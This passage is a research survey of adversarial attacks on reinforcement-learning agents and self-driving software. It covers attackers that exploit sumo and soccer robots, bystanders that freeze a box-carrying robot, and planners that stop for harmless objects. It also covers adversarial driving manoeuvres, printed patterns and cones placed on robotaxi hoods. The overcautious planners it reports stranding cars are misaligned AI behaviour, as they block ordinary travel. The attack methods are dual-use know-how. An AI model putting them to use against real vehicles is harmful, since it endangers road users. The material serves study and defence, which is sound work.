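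Another experiment points to the same gap. When the researchers started training the attacker from a normal opponent that already won many games against the victim, instead of from a random network, it did not improve. Gleave told Filan that self-play had reached a local equilibrium, meaning that neither side could gain by changing its behaviour slightly. An attacker that started from scratch could end up with very different behaviour, some of which beat the victim.

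### Sumo and the changed rule

The attacker could not lie down in humanoid sumo, so it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of games. Against the other two victims, the attacker won 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal opponents did.

These results are harder to interpret than the runner's results. Kneeling is a stable position and a reasonable tactic against an opponent that charges. A good wrestler should still be able to stay on its feet, so the 88% result shows a weakness in that victim. The other two results show only that a strange tactic worked about as well as ordinary wrestling, or somewhat worse.

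In the original game, a wrestler that fell before its opponent had touched it got a draw. Gleave and colleagues counted this as a loss, because otherwise an attack that worked without contact could never win. The change makes the attack's win rates higher than they would be under the original rule. The victims still had a reason to stay upright, because in their original training each wrestler lost 1,000 points for a draw, as much as for a defeat.

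Bui and colleagues reported draws separately, which makes a large difference to how successful the attacks look. In humanoid sumo, the original attack won 22% of games but won or drew 61%, while a normal opponent won 7% and drew almost none. In ant sumo, the original attack did worse than a normal opponent on both measures, winning 10% of games and winning or drawing 41%, against 39% and 56% for the normal ant. The strongest version of Bui and colleagues' own attack won only 3% of ant games but won or drew 80%, so it failed at winning but worked rather well at keeping the victim from winning. They explain that an ant can easily get a draw by jumping to the ground without touching its opponent.

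### Does a larger observation make an agent easier to attack?

Each number in a policy's observation is one dimension. Results were weaker in ant sumo, where the attacker controls 15 dimensions of the victim's observation instead of 24. Gleave and colleagues took this as support for their hypothesis that a victim is more vulnerable when its opponent controls more of these dimensions.

Two body types are weak evidence for a general rule, because any other difference between the bodies could produce the same result. Ants have four legs and a low centre of mass. Gleave told Filan that an ant stays up if it applies a constant force to its joints, while a humanoid has to keep balancing. Bansal and colleagues had noticed that an ant moving at random is still a good opponent in a small arena, whereas a random humanoid falls within a few steps. An attack that upsets the victim's balance would probably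 work less well against ants even if both bodies had the same number of dimensions. Filan suggested matching an ant attacker against a humanoid victim, which would help to separate these factors. Gleave agreed this would be interesting, but he and his colleagues had attacked only ready-made policies, and none existed for such a match.

*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) reports a better test. It used Simple Push, a game in which two players move around a flat surface with two landmarks. The defender knows which landmark is the target, and the aggressor has to infer it from the defender's movements. The attack failed in this game. Czempin and Gleave then let each player send one of 50 symbols to the other at every step. The symbols did not affect movement or the score, so the best policy would ignore them.

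With this channel added, the attack worked. An attacker playing as the defender got almost twice the normal score. As the aggressor, it needed about 20 million steps just to match the normal player. The attack failed with fewer than 25 symbols and succeeded with 50 or more.

This comparison is more convincing because the game and the physics stayed the same. However, training became less stable as the number of symbols grew, so the victims may have been worse players to begin with. The extra dimensions were also useless for the task, and a victim might handle useful ones better.

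In Czempin and Gleave's other game, Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam of light. Its observations have far fewer dimensions than the robots' do, yet attackers beat some of the victims. Other victims, which differed only in the random starting point of their training, were hard to beat. The two researchers concluded that dimensionality matters, but that an attack can succeed with fewer dimensions than the robot experiments had suggested.

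### Retraining the victim

The obvious defence is to train the victim against its attacker. Gleave and colleagues trained the runner for another 20 million steps, and the adversarial blocker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. A runner trained only against this blocker lost its ability to play against a normal one. When half of its training games were against normal opponents, the runner kept most of that ability, although the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%.

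The researchers then froze the retrained runner and trained a new blocker against it. In their slides, Gleave and colleagues report that the new blocker won 88% of games against the retrained runner and 76% against the original one, which it had never trained against. It won in a different way, by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner.

Retraining seems to have fixed one weakness without making the runner hard to beat. Tripping an opponent is closer to real blocking than lying at a distance in a strange pose, so the second attack is weaker evidence than the first that the runner was confused. Gleave and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging and thought that more rounds of retraining might protect against a wider range of attackers.

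Later results suggest that retraining against one attack protects only partly against others. In Bui and colleagues' tests, the original runner won 33% of games against their strongest attacker. A runner retrained against the 2019 attack won 46%, while one retrained against Bui and colleagues' attacker won 88%.

Czempin and Gleave tried training victims against a population of opponents from the start. In Simple Push, two opponents were enough to make the victim clearly more robust. In Laser Tag, attackers needed almost twice as many training steps to beat a victim trained against 80 opponents as to beat an ordinary self-play victim. But training that victim took 81 times as many steps in total, and attackers that continued training eventually beat it on average. This defence would be most useful where a developer can limit how often outsiders play against the system.

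### Why the policies cannot be ranked

A game is transitive if its players can be ranked so that a higher-ranked player beats a lower-ranked one. Penalty shootouts and sumo seem roughly transitive among humans, since professionals reliably beat amateurs. Gleave told Filan that before the project he would have guessed the penalty game was mostly transitive too.

The masking results contradict this for the trained robots, because which runner is better depends on the opponent. Against the normal blocker, the normal runner wins 53% of games and the masked runner wins 22%. Against the adversarial blocker, the normal runner wins only 14%, while the masked runner wins 99%.

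Gleave and colleagues present the result as a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The adversarial blocker beats the normal runner, the normal runner beats the normal blocker, the normal blocker beats the masked runner, and the masked runner beats the adversarial blocker. The normal runner's lead over the normal blocker is small enough to be chance, but the two runners' results against each blocker differ by far too much to be chance.

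The runner could therefore improve through self-play for hundreds of millions of steps and still lose to a blocker that would be useless against most opponents. *SUB-PLAY* (2024), a later study of attacks on teams of agents, describes adversarial policies as highly targeted, since they give up general ability in order to exploit one victim.

The cycle can arise even if the game has a best strategy. Gleave gave Filan the hypothetical example of a perfect player with an added component that resigns when it recognizes one particular weak opponent. That opponent now beats the player every time, though no one else can. A small flaw in a very good policy can therefore create such a cycle, and ordinary games may never reveal the flaw.

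### Beyond the original robots

Researchers still use these games. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes an attack on humanoid sumo, but calculates the reward at every step. At first the reward is mostly for staying upright, and fighting counts for more as the attacker's win rate rises.

The attack needs more care in games where both players can gain. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) tested it in STORM, a two-player coin-collecting game. An ordinary adversarial policy reduced every victim's reward to zero by not collecting any coins. This didn't reveal a weakness in the victims, because no partner could have done well with that policy. A modified attack that avoided self-sabotage did find a real weakness in an agent trained by self-play. The agent relied on the two players always moving around each other clockwise, and its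 reward fell from 240 in self-play to 4.6 under the attack.

Gleave and colleagues listed the main limits of their work in their slides. They had tested only one set of games and only victims trained by self-play. The attackers' movements affected the victims' observations in a simple, direct way. The victims were far from the best game-playing systems of the time. Gleave told Filan that he expected a program that looks several moves ahead to be much harder to beat, because an attacker would have to fool it even after it had examined the consequences of a bad move. Two years later, however, Wang and colleagues' attackers beat the Go program KataGo, which does look ahead, so looking ahead is not a complete protection.

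## Opponents that influence a task without taking part in it

The adversarial blocker and goalkeeper played directly against their victims, so they could always win some games by ordinary obstruction. A bystander makes a cleaner test because it has no role in the agent's task and cannot touch anything the agent needs. If the agent fails because of the bystander, the fault must lie in how the agent's policy responds to what it observes.

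### A robot that stops when someone stands in a corner

*Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lim and Soh, 2022) tests this kind of opponent in Blockland, a simple simulated world. A robot has to carry two boxes to a cart while a simulated human walks around on the other side of a road. Neither may cross the road, so the human can affect the robot only by appearing in its observations.

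Those observations are complete and contain only twelve numbers: the positions of both agents, both boxes and the cart, and the number of boxes each agent is holding. The human controls its own two coordinates, whereas the humanoid attackers controlled 24 numbers. Lim and Soh wanted to know whether the attack would still work when the victim had no complicated input to misread.

The experiment had three steps:

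1. They trained five robots for 800,000 steps each, alongside a human that chose its actions at random. The robots differed only in the random starting point of their training.
2. They froze each robot and trained three adversarial humans against it, also for 800,000 steps each. The human's reward was the negative of the robot's.
3. They ran each robot 30 times with the random human and 30 times with each of its own adversaries.

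The robot earns 1 point for picking up a box and 2 for placing it on the cart, so its maximum return is 6. It loses 0.005 points per step, and an episode lasts at most 500 steps. Every robot scored close to the maximum with the random human, but the mean return fell by up to 126% with an adversarial human.

A return can fall by more than 100% because it can go below zero. A robot that achieves nothing in 500 steps scores −2.5. If it normally averages about 5.5, a fall of 126% leaves it at about −1.4. A robot that delivered one box and then stopped would score 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, so an average of −1.4 means the robot delivered no boxes in well over half of the runs.

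It is unclear how many robots were affected. Lim and Soh write that "all three robots" did significantly worse against at least one of their own adversaries, but they had trained five robots and may have meant all five. Some adversaries may also have had little effect, since the claim covers only "at least one" per robot.

In most of the failures, the human loitered in a small area near the edge of the map, and the robot stopped moving. In one episode, the robot stopped on its way to the second box and stayed there until time ran out. It probably did not start moving again because its network has no memory. Once both agents are standing still, the network receives the same twelve numbers at every step and keeps favouring the same action.

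This is clearly an error, because the human across the road has no bearing on where the boxes should go.

### Attacks developed on other robots

Lim and Soh also paired each robot with humans that had trained against the other robots. The damage varied considerably between robots. With a human that had trained against the fourth robot, the third robot's mean return fell by 6.05 points, more than the maximum score, to below zero. The same human also hurt the second robot more than one of the adversaries trained against that robot did, so training directly against a victim did not always find its worst weakness.

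An attacker might therefore be able to practise on a substitute robot. But the substitutes in this experiment were unusually good, because all five robots had the same task, training method, network design and training partner. Robots that trained with the same random human would tend to have missed the same human positions in training, which may be why the attack transferred.

### Gaps in what the robot had experienced

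An ideal robot would ignore the human. The simplest way for a network to do this is to reduce the weights on the human's coordinates to zero, but Lim and Soh found that these weights did not shrink to zero during training.

An invented rule shows how this can happen. Suppose the robot keeps moving as long as a score, 1 − 0.5h, is above zero, where h is the human's distance from its usual area. If h stays below 1 in nearly all of training, the score stays above 0.5 and the robot always moves. The useless 0.5h term doesn't hurt the robot's performance there, so training does little to remove it. When an adversarial human goes to a place where h = 4, the score drops to −1 and the robot stops.

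Lim and Soh suspected a gap of this kind and tried a different training partner. The original human picked a new action at every step, so it often retraced its path. The new one picked a direction, walked that way for 5 to 15 steps, then picked another. A good robot finishes its task in about 90 steps. In that time, by a rough calculation that ignores the edges of the map, the original human typically gets about 8 steps from its starting point, and the new one about 31.

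The attack then almost completely stopped working. Lim and Soh tested the five new robots with fifteen adversaries, and the mean return was at least 5.52 in 72 of the 75 pairings. The lowest mean was 5.27, about 0.3 points below normal. A robot that gets stuck after one box loses about 5 points, so if each mean again covered 30 runs, two such failures would be enough to cause that drop.

Only the training partner's way of walking had changed, which is fairly good evidence that the weakness came from training on too few of the human's possible positions. The original human could have reached the harmful places too, but it probably went there too rarely for the robot to learn from them. Testing the robot with a human standing still in randomly chosen unfamiliar places would have shown whether any unfamiliar position stops the robot or only a few do.

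The security of the new robots is less certain. Lim and Soh do not say clearly whether they trained new adversaries against these robots or reused the old adversaries. If they reused the old ones, the test shows only that the new robots resist attacks developed on other robots. The retrained humanoid runner also resisted a known attacker but then lost to a new one.

The new robots had not learned to ignore the human either, because the weights on the human's coordinates were still not zero. Lim and Soh suggest that the robots had learned to respond correctly to a wide range of positions, but they did not test this. They also used only one training algorithm, PPO, so they could not tell whether the weakness came from neural networks in general or from something specific to PPO.

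The results also complicate the idea that agents are easier to attack when opponents control more of their input. Controlling two coordinates was enough here, but Czempin and Gleave could not attack the victims in Simple Push, a low-dimensional game, until they added a message channel. Their victims had trained against opponents that were also learning, and had probably met a wider range of opponent behaviour than a robot that practised beside a random walker.

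### Why broader training helps, and where it becomes difficult

Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, give a simple example of how broader experience removes a false cue. An agent starts at one end of a cross-shaped map and has to reach the centre. Each of the four training versions has its own starting point and background colour. An agent that practises only the best route in each version always sees a given colour with the same correct move, so it can learn to choose its move by colour. This fails when the background is white.

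If the agent also explores the other arms of the cross in each version, it sees every colour with every correct move. Colour then no longer predicts the correct move, although the agent has still never seen a white background. Like the background colour, the human's position in Blockland is irrelevant to the task, but the network can still come to depend on it.

Reinforcement-learning methods often estimate the value of each state, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from there, and more experience can make these estimates worse. When Weltevrede and colleagues added random moves to an agent's training data, the agent did slightly better on new maps, but its value estimates became less accurate. Inaccurate estimates can create new false cues. The researchers' method, Explore-Go, starts each episode with a period of pure exploration and then trains the agent from wherever it ends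 up. This improved both the value estimates and performance on new maps.

Exploration of this kind would probably not have solved the problem in Blockland. The robot can visit more places, but it cannot send the human anywhere, so the developer has to vary the human's behaviour. Weltevrede and colleagues also tested on randomly drawn maps. An attacker looks for the worst case, so coverage that is good enough for a random new map may still leave a gap the attacker can find.

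The same caution applies to *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026), which compares a policy trained with adversarial self-play to a baseline in simulated driving. The paper reduces each network's internal memory to three dimensions, divides that space into 8,000 cells and counts how many the policy uses during evaluation. The adversarially trained policy used 35.7% and the baseline 19.3%. The paper presents this wider range as the direct explanation for better performance in new scenarios, but the comparison shows only that the two occurred together. The cell count also measures variety inside the network, not the variety of situations on the road.

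Complete coverage soon becomes impossible as people are added. One person on a map with 400 positions can be in 400 places, but ten people can be arranged in about 10²⁶ ways. Lim and Soh acknowledge that their remedy may be infeasible in more complex settings. Czempin and Gleave are somewhat more hopeful, suggesting that the number of training opponents an agent needs may depend more on how many broad strategies a game allows than on how many states it has. This would explain why Simple Push, which has only a handful of strategies, was easier to secure than Laser Tag.

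### Neutral units in StarCraft II and in traffic

In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues test the bystander in busier environments, including small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. The victims control one army, and the game's built-in program controls their enemy. The attacker controls a few third-party units that do not directly harm the victims' army. While the victims were training, these units moved at random, much like the first human in Blockland.

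The other environment is highway-env, a simplified driving simulator. The attacker controls three cars. The highway scenario has three victim cars and two other vehicles, and the intersection scenario has one victim car and two other vehicles.

Earlier attackers usually received the negative of the victim's reward. Peng and colleagues assume that an outsider does not know the victim's reward, so they build a substitute from the ways the victim can fail, which they call failure paths. The two main ones are damage to the victim and delay to its task. In the simpler version of the method, the attacker receives points for both at every step, with weights the researchers set by hand. But calculating these points requires a view of the whole environment, which a bystander would not have.

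Their main version therefore estimates the reward from what the attacker's own units can observe:

1. The attacker plays a full episode and records its partial observations at each step.
2. At the end, it learns whether the victims completed their task. The episode is worth 0 if they did and a large positive number if they failed.
3. An LSTM, a type of neural network with a memory, assigns an estimated reward to each step. The training procedure adjusts it so that these estimates add up to the value of the whole episode.
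4. The attacker uses the estimates as its step-by-step reward while it continues to practise.

For example, if a failure is worth 10 and the estimates add up to 7, the error is (10 − 7)² = 9. Over many episodes, the network should learn to give higher estimates to situations that usually come before a failure. The attacker needs to know how each episode ended, but not the victims' observations, actions or weights. It also needs a lot of training. On a map with eight soldiers on each side, training two attackers took about 2 million episodes, compared with 18 million for a traditional reward.

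### How large the reported effects are

According to the paper's introduction, the attack reduced the victims' win rates by 96%, 90%, 87% and 96% on four StarCraft II maps, and by 80% and 40% in the two driving scenes. Readers can use the win rates in the paper's results to check whether these reductions are relative or absolute.

| Scene | Win rate without attack | Win rate under attack | Fall in percentage points | Relative fall | Fall stated in the introduction |
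|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One soldier against one | 100% | 4% | 96 | 96% | 96% |
| One large walker against 30 small creatures | 100% | 10% | 90 | 90% | 90% |
| Eight soldiers against eight | 95% | 8% | 87 | 92% | 87% |
| Mixed teams of ten | 96% | 0% | 96 | 100% | 96% |
| Highway | 100% | 12% | 88 | 88% | 80% |
| Intersection | 72% | 28% | 44 | 61% | 40% |

The StarCraft II figures are absolute falls in percentage points. The driving figures match neither the absolute nor the relative falls, though they are closer to the absolute ones. Elsewhere, the introduction gives 90% and 45% for the same two scenes. The victim at the intersection was already unreliable, failing in 28% of runs without any attack.

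### Misled or obstructed?

Peng and colleagues describe their victims as misled, but the attacker's reward does not depend on how the victims fail. A neutral soldier can stand in a narrow passage, and a neutral car can drive slowly in front of the victim. Either would delay the task even if the victim responded perfectly. These neutral agents take no side, but unlike the human behind the road, they share the victim's space.

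None of the experiments shows whether the attackers succeeded by confusing the victims or by obstructing them. More attackers generally did more damage, and victims with harder tasks were easier to defeat. Confusion could explain both results, but so could obstruction, because three cars can block more road than one and a short delay could defeat an army that would otherwise only just win. Peng and colleagues criticize earlier work on attacks against teams for a similar gap. In that work, the attacker controlled one team member, so the team might have failed because it had lost an ally rather than because the attacker had influenced the others.

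Peng and colleagues also froze three attackers and retrained the victims against them, which raised the victims' win rate under attack from 0% to 80%. The victims could therefore win despite these attackers, so the original policy had a real weakness. However, the experiment doesn't show whether the victims learned to walk around an obstruction or to stop reacting to a distraction. The retrained victims also won only 35% of games without the attackers, down from 95%, and Peng and colleagues report that the retraining had not settled. The paper is inconsistent about which map the experiment used.

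Results for the defences are also mixed. With CAMP, a defence designed for edited inputs, the victims' win rate in the one-against-one battle was 6%, compared with 4% without it. At the intersection, CAMP raised the win rate under attack from 28% to 44%. PATROL, designed for adversarial policies in two-player games, raised the win rate in the one-against-one battle to 82%. That rate fell to 38% when Peng and colleagues retrained the attackers and changed how many there were.

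The masking test that Gleave and colleagues used on the humanoid runner would help, but its results would be harder to interpret in traffic. If the victim drove better with the neutral cars removed from its input, their appearance must have been misleading it. Worse driving would show little, because a car that cannot detect its neighbours will hit them.

Another test would keep the neutral cars in the victim's observations but let them pass through the victim, reproducing the separation that the road provides in Blockland. Any failures that remained could not be due to physical blocking. But a competent driver would also brake for a car that appeared to be in the way, so the victim's delay would need to be compared with that driver's. Czempin and Gleave describe an experiment by Kuutti and colleagues that avoids part of this problem by limiting the attacking vehicles to collisions that the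 victim could have prevented. Driving policies trained by imitation were still vulnerable.

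## Self-driving cars in planner tests and on city streets

The victims in highway-env were learned policies in a very simple simulator. A self-driving car on a real road usually runs several programs one after another. Perception turns camera, radar and lidar data into a list of nearby objects, and prediction estimates where they will go. Planning then decides whether to drive on, stop or change lanes, and control turns that decision into steering and braking. Perception usually relies on neural networks. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reported that planning in industry mostly used hand-written rules and that learned planners were still experimental.

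An attacker can therefore exploit either a learned component or a hand-written rule. The learned component may misjudge situations that were rare in its training, as the robot in Blockland did, while the rule may stop the car unnecessarily even when it works as its programmers intended.

### Ordinary objects that make a planner stop

Wan and colleagues built a testing program called PlanFuzz to find planning rules that are too cautious. It searches for objects and road users that a car should ignore but that make its planner stop, brake hard or give up a necessary lane change. The attacker in their threat model can leave boxes or bicycles beside the road, drive a car nearby or stand on the pavement, but cannot tamper with the car's software or block its path.

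PlanFuzz was tested on two versions of Apollo, made by the Chinese company Baidu, and one version of Autoware. Both are open-source systems that can drive real cars. PlanFuzz needs the planner's source code, so it is a tool for developers.

The main difficulty was deciding when a stop is wrong, since a car should stop for some objects, such as a box in the middle of its lane. Wan and colleagues wrote conditions under which the planner should always carry on. For example, if every stationary object is outside the lane, the car should keep following the lane. They based these conditions on driving norms, such as a drivers' handbook's advice not to block normal traffic.

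The search worked as follows:

1. The researchers recorded 40 simulated drives in eight situations, such as changing lanes or crossing a junction. Each planning decision in a recording could serve as a starting point, which gave 28,789 in total.
2. PlanFuzz added objects at random and moved any that broke the conditions. It shifted a box that lay in the lane, for example, to the nearest place outside it.
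3. It ran the planner and measured how close the code had come to a wrong decision.
4. It kept the most promising arrangements, altered and combined them, and tried again.

The third step matters because a planner may output only "go" or "stop", so the search can't use the output to measure its progress. PlanFuzz instead measures how close the values in the planner's code are to changing the decision. For example, if the planner treats a lane as blocked when less than 2.11 metres of width is free, an arrangement that leaves 2.2 metres is closer to blocking it than one that leaves 2.6. PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find each flaw from a suitable starting point. Without this measure it took about 4.5 times as long, and a general-purpose testing tool found no flaws in 24 hours.

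PlanFuzz found nine flaws.

| Situation | System | What set off the flaw | What the planner did | Flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | Apollo, Autoware | Objects beside the lane | Stopped permanently | 2 |
| Following a lane | Autoware | Cars in other lanes | Braked hard | 1 |
| Changing lanes | Apollo | A car following behind | Stayed in its lane | 1 |
| Passing a stopped vehicle | Apollo | A vehicle parked beyond it, or an object off the road | Stayed behind it permanently | 2 |
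| Crossing at traffic lights | Apollo | A pedestrian standing nearby or walking away | Stopped, in one case permanently | 2 |
| Crossing at a stop sign | Apollo | Bicycles parked off the road | Waited permanently | 1 |

Because of the first flaw, Apollo treated an empty, narrow city lane as blocked when there was an object just outside each edge. Apollo kept 0.4 metres between the car and any stationary object, so a 2.7-metre lane had only 2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres of usable width, less than the 2.11 metres it assumed for the car. Autoware's safety margin was three times as large.

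The stop-sign flaw came from Apollo's rule for taking turns. Apollo listed the vehicles and bicycles that had reached the junction first and waited for them to leave. It checked so far beyond the lane that the list included bicycles parked beside the road, so the car kept waiting for them.

Wan and colleagues also ran three of the attacks in a simulator with the complete driving system. Autoware stopped the car about 10 metres before two boxes that were well clear of the lane. The car was still there half an hour later, and the researchers concluded from the code that it would never drive on.

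In the one test beyond simulation, the team drove a Lincoln car by hand along a marked lane in a parking lot, past a cardboard box and a bin, while its lidar recorded the scene. They then fed the recording to Autoware, which detected both objects correctly and decided to stop in every frame, so the flaw was not caused by unrealistic simulated sensor data. But Autoware was not driving the car, so the test doesn't show what would have happened after the car stopped, or whether a safety operator would have got it moving again.

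Eight of the nine flaws came from overly cautious rules or safety margins, and the ninth was probably a programming mistake, which developers can simply correct. A smaller safety margin would let the car past the boxes, but might also let it hit something. Wan and colleagues suggest reducing the margin at low speed, when a car needs less room, but they leave open how to do this safely.

These planners had accurate information and followed their rules, but a competent driver would have kept driving. By that standard the planners made an error, even though no neural network misinterpreted its input.

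### When another vehicle's driving is the attack

The cars that PlanFuzz added to a scene followed fixed paths. In *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*, Song, Ozmen and colleagues (2023) instead used an attacking car that adjusted its steering, braking and acceleration to the victim's responses. Their program, Acero, searches for manoeuvres that make a self-driving car leave its lane or hit something other than the attacker.

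The attacking car must obey traffic signals and speed limits, drive on the correct side of the road, keep a safe distance and avoid all collisions. It may use at most 60% of full throttle, braking or steering, which rules out slamming on the brakes in front of the victim. Song and colleagues wanted attacks that looked innocent to a bystander and left the attacker unharmed.

At each step, Acero tries several commands in the simulator and measures how close each one brings the victim to failure. It then rewinds the scene and carries out the most harmful command. For collisions, the measure uses the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car 20 metres from an obstacle and approaching it at 5 metres per second has 4 seconds left.

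Acero attacked Autoware and openpilot, a driver-assistance system that requires a human to stay alert. It made them fail in 341 of 7,000 simulated tests, or about 5%. Openpilot failed in 219 of its 2,000 tests and Autoware in 122 of its 5,000, but the two systems faced different tasks, so these figures don't show which is safer. About 73% of the failures ended in a collision. In the others, openpilot left its lane without hitting anything.

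Song and colleagues sorted the successful attacks into 28 distinct manoeuvres and looked for the cause of each:

- In 13, the attacking car blocked the victim's view until it was too late to react.
- In 10, the perception software misclassified an object, lost track of it or predicted its path wrongly.
- In 5, all against Autoware, the information was correct but the planner made a bad decision.

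In one attack, a car blocked openpilot's view by slowing down in front of it just before a curve, then sped up and turned. Openpilot went straight on, mounted the pavement and hit a wall. A human driver would probably have noticed the curve beforehand and remembered it during the second or so that the other car was in the way, but openpilot used only a short history of camera images, which were accurate but didn't show the curve.

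Another attack exploited an error in Autoware's predictions. Autoware normally stopped for a police car standing in its path. But when the attacking car pretended to cut in and then swerved past the police car, Autoware assigned the attacker's predicted path to the police car. It therefore predicted that the police car would turn out of the way, and drove into it.

At least one of the planning failures had a simple fix. Autoware had a setting for slowing down near obstacles, but it was off by default. When the researchers switched it on and repeated the attack, the car braked in time.

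The attacks were sensitive to small changes. Song and colleagues replayed one attack from each group with random errors of up to 5% in the attacking car's commands, and about a quarter of the replays succeeded. They conclude that a human driver could carry out such an attack. This is possible, but a human would probably make larger errors, and an attacker who failed might be caught in the collision. Changing the weather also made the attacks less reliable, and they succeeded in only 37% of the conditions tested for openpilot and 23% for Autoware.

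The simulated cars also lacked automatic emergency braking, which would prevent some of the collisions. Song and colleagues point out that such systems often miss pedestrians and cyclists, and that sudden braking can cause a crash with the car behind. They did not test any of the manoeuvres on real roads, for safety reasons.

Wan and colleagues found cars that gave obstacles too much room, while Song and colleagues recommend more cautious settings in some cases. Both teams tested the same release of Autoware, though not necessarily the same planning module. Autoware would wait forever beside harmless boxes, and an attacker could also make it hit a police car. A developer who changes a safety margin to stop the first attack could make the second easier, so each change needs testing against both.

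### Newer searches for dangerous driving

An attacker can also harm a car that isn't directly behind it. *D4+* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) simulates a line of cars that use adaptive cruise control, with the attacker in front. The attacker wants the cars behind it to crash into each other but not into it.

Each following car sets its acceleration with a hand-written formula:

a = Kₚ × (gap − desired gap) + Kᵥ × (speed of car ahead − own speed).

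Kₚ and Kᵥ are fixed numbers that determine how strongly the car reacts to distance and to speed. Suppose they are 0.1 and 0.5, the gap is 5 metres too small and the car ahead is 2 metres per second slower. The acceleration is then 0.1 × (−5) + 0.5 × (−2) = −1.5 metres per second squared, so the car brakes. The car behind it responds to that braking, and each following car responds to the one in front. The attacker can therefore affect the third car without being directly in front of it.

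In earlier work, Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues allowed the attacker only fixed patterns, such as repeated stopping and starting. In *D4+*, the attacker can choose any throttle or brake setting at each moment, and the researchers report that this led to harmful manoeuvres they had not found before. They also point out that if one manoeuvre works against a popular system, malicious drivers could use it against cars worldwide.

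*World Models as Adversaries* (2026) applies the approach to Plan-R1, a motion planner that chooses the car's path. A learned adversary controls one or more nearby vehicles. In one example, two of them close in on the planner's route together, and the planner collides or nearly collides, though it gets through the same scene in normal traffic. The attack mainly reduced how far the car got and how much time it had to avoid a collision. The car's compliance with traffic rules hardly changed, so a test that counted only rule violations would have missed most of the effect.

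The paper also describes training a new version of the planner against these adversaries. In the paper's examples, the new version reacts earlier and avoids the failure in the same scene, so the original planner could have done better in those cases.

Searches of this kind also produce crashes that no driver could have prevented, which show nothing about the quality of the planner. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tries to separate these from avoidable crashes by comparing the self-driving car with models of a "careful and competent" driver taken from regulations. It looks for collisions that such a driver could have avoided. According to the paper, a large share of the collisions it found were avoidable under several different driver models. The result depends on how well those models represent a good driver, but the method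 at least makes the standard explicit.

### When the rest of the car overrules a fooled network

An attack can succeed against one neural network without changing how the car drives. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, using printed patterns, the kind of attack Buddareddygari and colleagues had tried in CarRacing. The targets were TCP, NEAT and Rails, three complete driving agents from a public research competition. All three ran in the CARLA simulator with their code unchanged.

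The attacker had white-box access to each agent's neural network but not to the rest of the agent. For each agent and location, the researchers designed a pattern and inserted it into the simulated scene. Some patterns were meant to make the car stop and others to make it steer the wrong way.

The stopping attack worked on all three agents. Neither random noise nor a pattern designed without allowing for the simulator's lighting affected TCP. The successful pattern stopped the car in all three repetitions. However, the researchers had switched off lighting effects on the pattern because the simulator's daylight washed out its colours, which they could not do for a printed pattern on a real road.

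The steering attack changed the networks' predictions but did not move the cars out of their lanes. TCP and NEAT use their networks to predict a series of points along the road ahead, and a separate controller steers towards them. If the predicted points lead too far from the planned route, a hand-written rule discards them and the car steers towards the next GPS target instead. On a straight road, the pattern made TCP's network aim left, but the car stayed in its lane.

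Wong and colleagues then tested which part of the agent had stopped the attack. When they switched off TCP's GPS rule, the same pattern made the car leave its lane. NEAT still followed the turn with its rule switched off, probably because its controller smoothed out the network's error. In another test, they replaced the network's output with a constant left turn, and the rules still kept the car in its lane. They estimate that TCP's GPS rules alone make steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

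This defence can catch a wrong turn but not an unnecessary stop, because its rules compare the car's direction with its planned route, and a stopped car is still on its route. To overrule the stop, the agent would need evidence that the road was clear, and if it were wrong, the car could hit someone.

The agents were research systems that relied on cameras. Wong and colleagues know of no deployed car that uses these agents, and newer competition entries increasingly add lidar, so the study doesn't establish that a commercial robotaxi would stop for a printed pattern. Its results do suggest caution about tests of a network alone, because an attack that succeeds in such a test is only weak evidence that it would work against a whole car.

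*SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on self-driving cars, notes that a wrong prediction about another vehicle causes a crash or hard braking only if that vehicle is close enough to affect the victim. Many studies show that an attack works in single frames but don't show that the effect lasts. The review does describe one physical demonstration, in which objects around a parked car caused errors in lidar detection and prediction, and the victim braked hard to give way to the parked car.

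An attacker could try to prolong the effect by following the victim's movements. *Beyond Crash* (2026) combines a printed-pattern attack with driving. The attacking car shows patterns on a rear display and adjusts its position in front of the victim. At a red light it stops and switches the display off, so the victim obeys the light as usual and passengers are less likely to notice the attack. This attack is much harder to carry out than one using a fixed sign, because the attacker has to keep the right distance and angle while driving in traffic.

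### What people have done to robotaxis

Passengers and other drivers had already encountered cautious behaviour by self-driving cars on real streets before Wan and colleagues published their tests. In one video they cite, a Waymo robotaxi stopped in the road at a construction zone, although the traffic cones stood beside its path and did not block it. Other drivers had to use the oncoming lane to get past. The car sent two requests for help to remote staff, which made things worse, and a roadside team had to come out. The incident delayed the trip by more than 10 minutes.

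Nobody had placed those cones to trap the car. The display inside the car showed its surroundings correctly, so Wan and colleagues suspect a planning flaw like the ones PlanFuzz found. There was no official explanation. Other videos show Waymo cars stuck in a parking lot where nothing else was moving, and at a junction where they blocked traffic.

Some drivers deliberately took advantage of this caution. Waymo's cars had trouble pulling away from stop signs because passing drivers did not let them in. Uber and Volvo also complained of drivers "bullying" self-driving cars, and Volvo planned to leave its first self-driving cars unmarked so that other drivers would not recognize them. Whether a driver broke the law depends on who had the right of way.

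In the summer of 2023, a protest group called Safe Street Rebel stopped Waymo and Cruise robotaxis in San Francisco by placing traffic cones on their hoods. The cars stayed where they were until someone removed the cone. The method required no knowledge of the software. Waymo called the protests vandalism. A cone does no lasting damage, but disabling someone else's car in the road may break laws against obstructing traffic or tampering with vehicles.

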